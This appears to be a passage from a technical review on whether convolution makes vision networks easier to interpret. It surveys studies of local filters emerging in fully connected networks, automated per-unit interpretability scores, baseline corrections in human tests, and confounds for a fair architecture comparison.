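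In the neurons that kept the most weights, the remaining weights formed local patches. Some were lines with positive weights beside negative ones, much like Gabor filters, and others were patches of colour. Similar filters appeared at different places in the image, a partial form of weight sharing that was not built into the network. Neurons in the middle of the ranking showed no such clear patterns, so pictures of the most connected neurons make the network look more readable than it is. But those neurons matter most, since removing them reduced accuracy much faster than removing the least connected ones.

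The local filters depended on both the amount of data and the task. Pellegrini and Biroli repeated the experiment with progressively less data, down to 2% of the images (about 26,000). With the smallest sets, pruning no longer helped, and the remaining weights were scattered as they would be after random pruning. This might help explain why d'Ascoli and colleagues saw no move towards local weights in ordinary training on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. Neyshabur did get local weights from CIFAR-10, so a suitable penalty may make up for a lack of data.

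To test the effect of the task, they sorted the same images' 1,000 classes into ten groups, once by meaning, such as dogs or devices, and once arbitrarily. The network reached 36% accuracy on the meaningful groups and at most 13% on the arbitrary ones, where guessing would give about 10%. Local filters appeared only with the meaningful groups. To form them, the network therefore needs a task it can learn as well as photographs full of edges.

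Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, looked for the property of the images that leads pruning to produce local filters. They made a Gaussian copy of the small ImageNet pictures, with the same average brightness at each pixel and the same correlation between every pair of pixels, but no sharp edges. Pruning a network trained on this copy left no local filters.

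With the real pictures, they pruned 30% of the remaining weights in each of ten rounds, which left 2.8% of the weights (0.7¹⁰). This gave more compact filters than removing the same share in one step, and random pruning gave none. They suggest a feedback loop in which pruning tends to remove the weights that blur a neuron's response to edges, so the next round of training starts from a network that already responds to edges more strongly.

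Fully connected networks can also develop local weights without any pruning or penalty. Ingrosso and Goldt trained one with 100 hidden neurons on two kinds of artificial 28×28 images that differed only in the size of their patches of similar brightness. The network labelled more than 98% correctly. About half the neurons developed weights concentrated in one small area, while the other half developed wavy patterns across the whole image. When they used Gaussian images with the same correlations, the network was only slightly less accurate, but none of its neurons developed local weights.

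They also trained a convolutional network on a one-dimensional version of the task, and its filters closely resembled the localised weights of the fully connected network. This is probably the most direct comparison of the two architectures, and their local patterns differed little. But the images were artificial, and the fully connected network was trained on ten million of them.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out why this happens for a single ReLU neuron early in training. The update to the weight on each pixel has two parts. One only limits the overall size of the weights. The other is φ(r), where r is the correlation between that pixel and the neuron's total. For Gaussian images, φ(r) is simply 0.80r. For images whose pixels are all fully black or fully white, it grows faster than r:

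| Correlation r | φ(r), Gaussian images | φ(r), black-and-white images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

In black-and-white images, training therefore gives an extra increase to the weights on pixels that already correlate most with the neuron's output. Distant pixels are almost independent in these images, so the most correlated pixels lie close together, and a slight bump in the starting weights can grow into a local patch. Lufkin and colleagues also show that images can be non-Gaussian without producing local weights. One example would be Gaussian images that each have a randomly chosen contrast.

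In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) report a similar effect in large fully connected networks trained on up to 12 million photographs. Their pictures of the first 25 neurons show weights that become more structured and more localised as the number of photographs increases.

This worked only with data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, for instance by flipping or cropping them. Without it, the weights stayed largely structureless even with all 12 million photographs. Cropping shifts the image slightly each time, so a neuron receives the same edge in several nearby positions. This gives the neuron some of the extra examples that a convolutional filter gets from weight sharing.

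### Whether the architecture is the cause

Even if no fully connected network had readable patterns, that would not show that convolution alone produces them. Shuffling the pixels of every training image in the same way leaves a convolutional network's architecture unchanged, but each window then covers pixels from all over the original image, so there are no edges for a filter to learn. Bachmann and colleagues note that shuffling severely harms convolutional networks.

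The patterns therefore need images with local structure and a task that depends on it. Convolution seems to make them easier to learn, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The fully connected networks needed a special penalty, repeated pruning or millions of examples, while convolutional networks routinely learn edge filters.

This applies mainly to the first layer, where most of the evidence comes from. Pellegrini and Biroli found that second-layer neurons also drew on fairly compact areas of the image, but the location of a neuron's input doesn't show what the neuron detects. Convolution may not help with other kinds of explainability. In tests of modularity, for example, small convolutional networks failed a comparison with shuffled copies that many fully connected networks passed.

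### Automated scores for different layers

Comparing deeper features requires a test of what units respond to. In the human tests described earlier, people used strongly and weakly activating examples to predict which of two new images would activate a unit more. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated this test. A program uses a model of human similarity judgements to compare each new image with the two sets of examples, then estimates the probability of a correct choice. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 trials.

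The scores correlated with the human results at 0.98 across models and at 0.80 across single units, the latter close to the maximum that the noise in the human answers allows. The researchers also used the scores to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in each of two networks before testing them on people. People did much better on the units rated easy.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models. Linear layers, in which each output has a weight to every input, scored higher than convolutional layers, and both mostly scored higher than normalisation layers. The differences were small, but statistically significant because there were so many units.

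The study tells us very little about how readable fully connected networks are when they take whole images as input and have neurons with a separate weight for every pixel. In vision transformers, it counted only the linear layers in the attention heads. These apply the same weights to every patch of the image, which makes them equivalent to convolutions with a 1×1 window. The study also left out the first and last layers of every model.

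Wider layers also scored higher. Scores fell over the first fifth of a network's depth, rose for most of the rest, and dropped again near the end. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a ResNet-50, the average score jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass through the training data, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that training replaces simple detectors, such as those for colours, with more complex ones.

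Before any training, the ResNet-50 scored above chance on interpretability. Its units seemed to respond mostly to colour, which people can predict fairly easily.

### Newer comparisons of models

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a problem with the test. They repeated it for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range. These images contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so people should have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer, apparently by ruling out the image that looked like the weakly activating examples.

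In the original test, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for the transformer, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 covers 23 of the 40 points between its baseline and a perfect score, or 58%, and the transformer covers 26.4 of 46.4, or 57%, so by this measure the two are nearly equal. With either correction, the original result doesn't show that the convolutional network is easier to understand. The automated score uses the same kind of test, so it may have the same problem.

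Colin and colleagues then used a different test on six vision transformers. Participants saw examples of what activates a feature and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. The features came from sparse autoencoders. On a scale where 50 is chance, four models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture scored as follows:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on labelled images | 86.0 |
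| CLIP, on images with captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3, on images without labels | 79.6 |
| SigLIP, on images with captions | 71.4 |

Training alone can therefore change the score by almost 15 points, so a comparison of two architectures would have to use the same training method for both, or at least show a difference larger than this.

One of their results gives some support to the case for convolution. Models whose features were active in small, compact areas tended to be easier to understand, whereas accuracy on other tasks made no difference. Convolution limits each unit's input to a small area, so it might encourage such features. But this pattern comes from only six models, none of them convolutional. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on single units and found no meaningful relationship between how localised a unit's activity was and how well people predicted it.

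Automatic measures could extend such comparisons to many more architectures, provided they work the same way on each one. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) score units by clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy. Before scoring a unit, their method crops the example images to the part that activated it. They used a rougher cropping technique for vision transformers because the usual one was not available. If a transformer and a convolutional network get different scores, part of the difference could come from the cropping.

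### Confounds in a direct comparison

A convincing study would train a convolutional and a fully connected network on the same photographs and test their features in the same way. At least five differences other than convolution could affect the result.

| Confound | How it could mislead | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | More accurate models tend to score lower, and fully connected networks are usually less accurate | Compare networks of equal accuracy |
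| Data | Fully connected networks may develop local weights only with far more images | Repeat with training sets of several sizes |
| Regularisation | Penalties, pruning and augmentation can produce local weights | Test each architecture with and without them |
| Depth | Scores change with depth, and only first-layer weights connect to pixels | Compare first layers with first layers, and deeper layers separately |
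| Choice of units | The most connected neurons have the clearest patterns | Draw units at random and report all of them |

Accuracy is the hardest of these to control. When Bachmann and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone, their best fully connected network reached 75.4%, compared with 93.2% for a ResNet18. Stopping the convolutional network's training early would close the gap, but it could give that network an unfair advantage, because the ResNet-50's units scored highest after a single pass through the data. Raising the fully connected network's accuracy would be better. One of the group's fully connected networks reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10 after first training on the 12 million photographs.

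The study should also include a locally connected network, which has the same small windows but no weight sharing. If its filters were as readable as the convolutional ones, the readability would come from the small windows. If they were much noisier, weight sharing would matter more for readability than we would expect from Neyshabur's accuracy figures.
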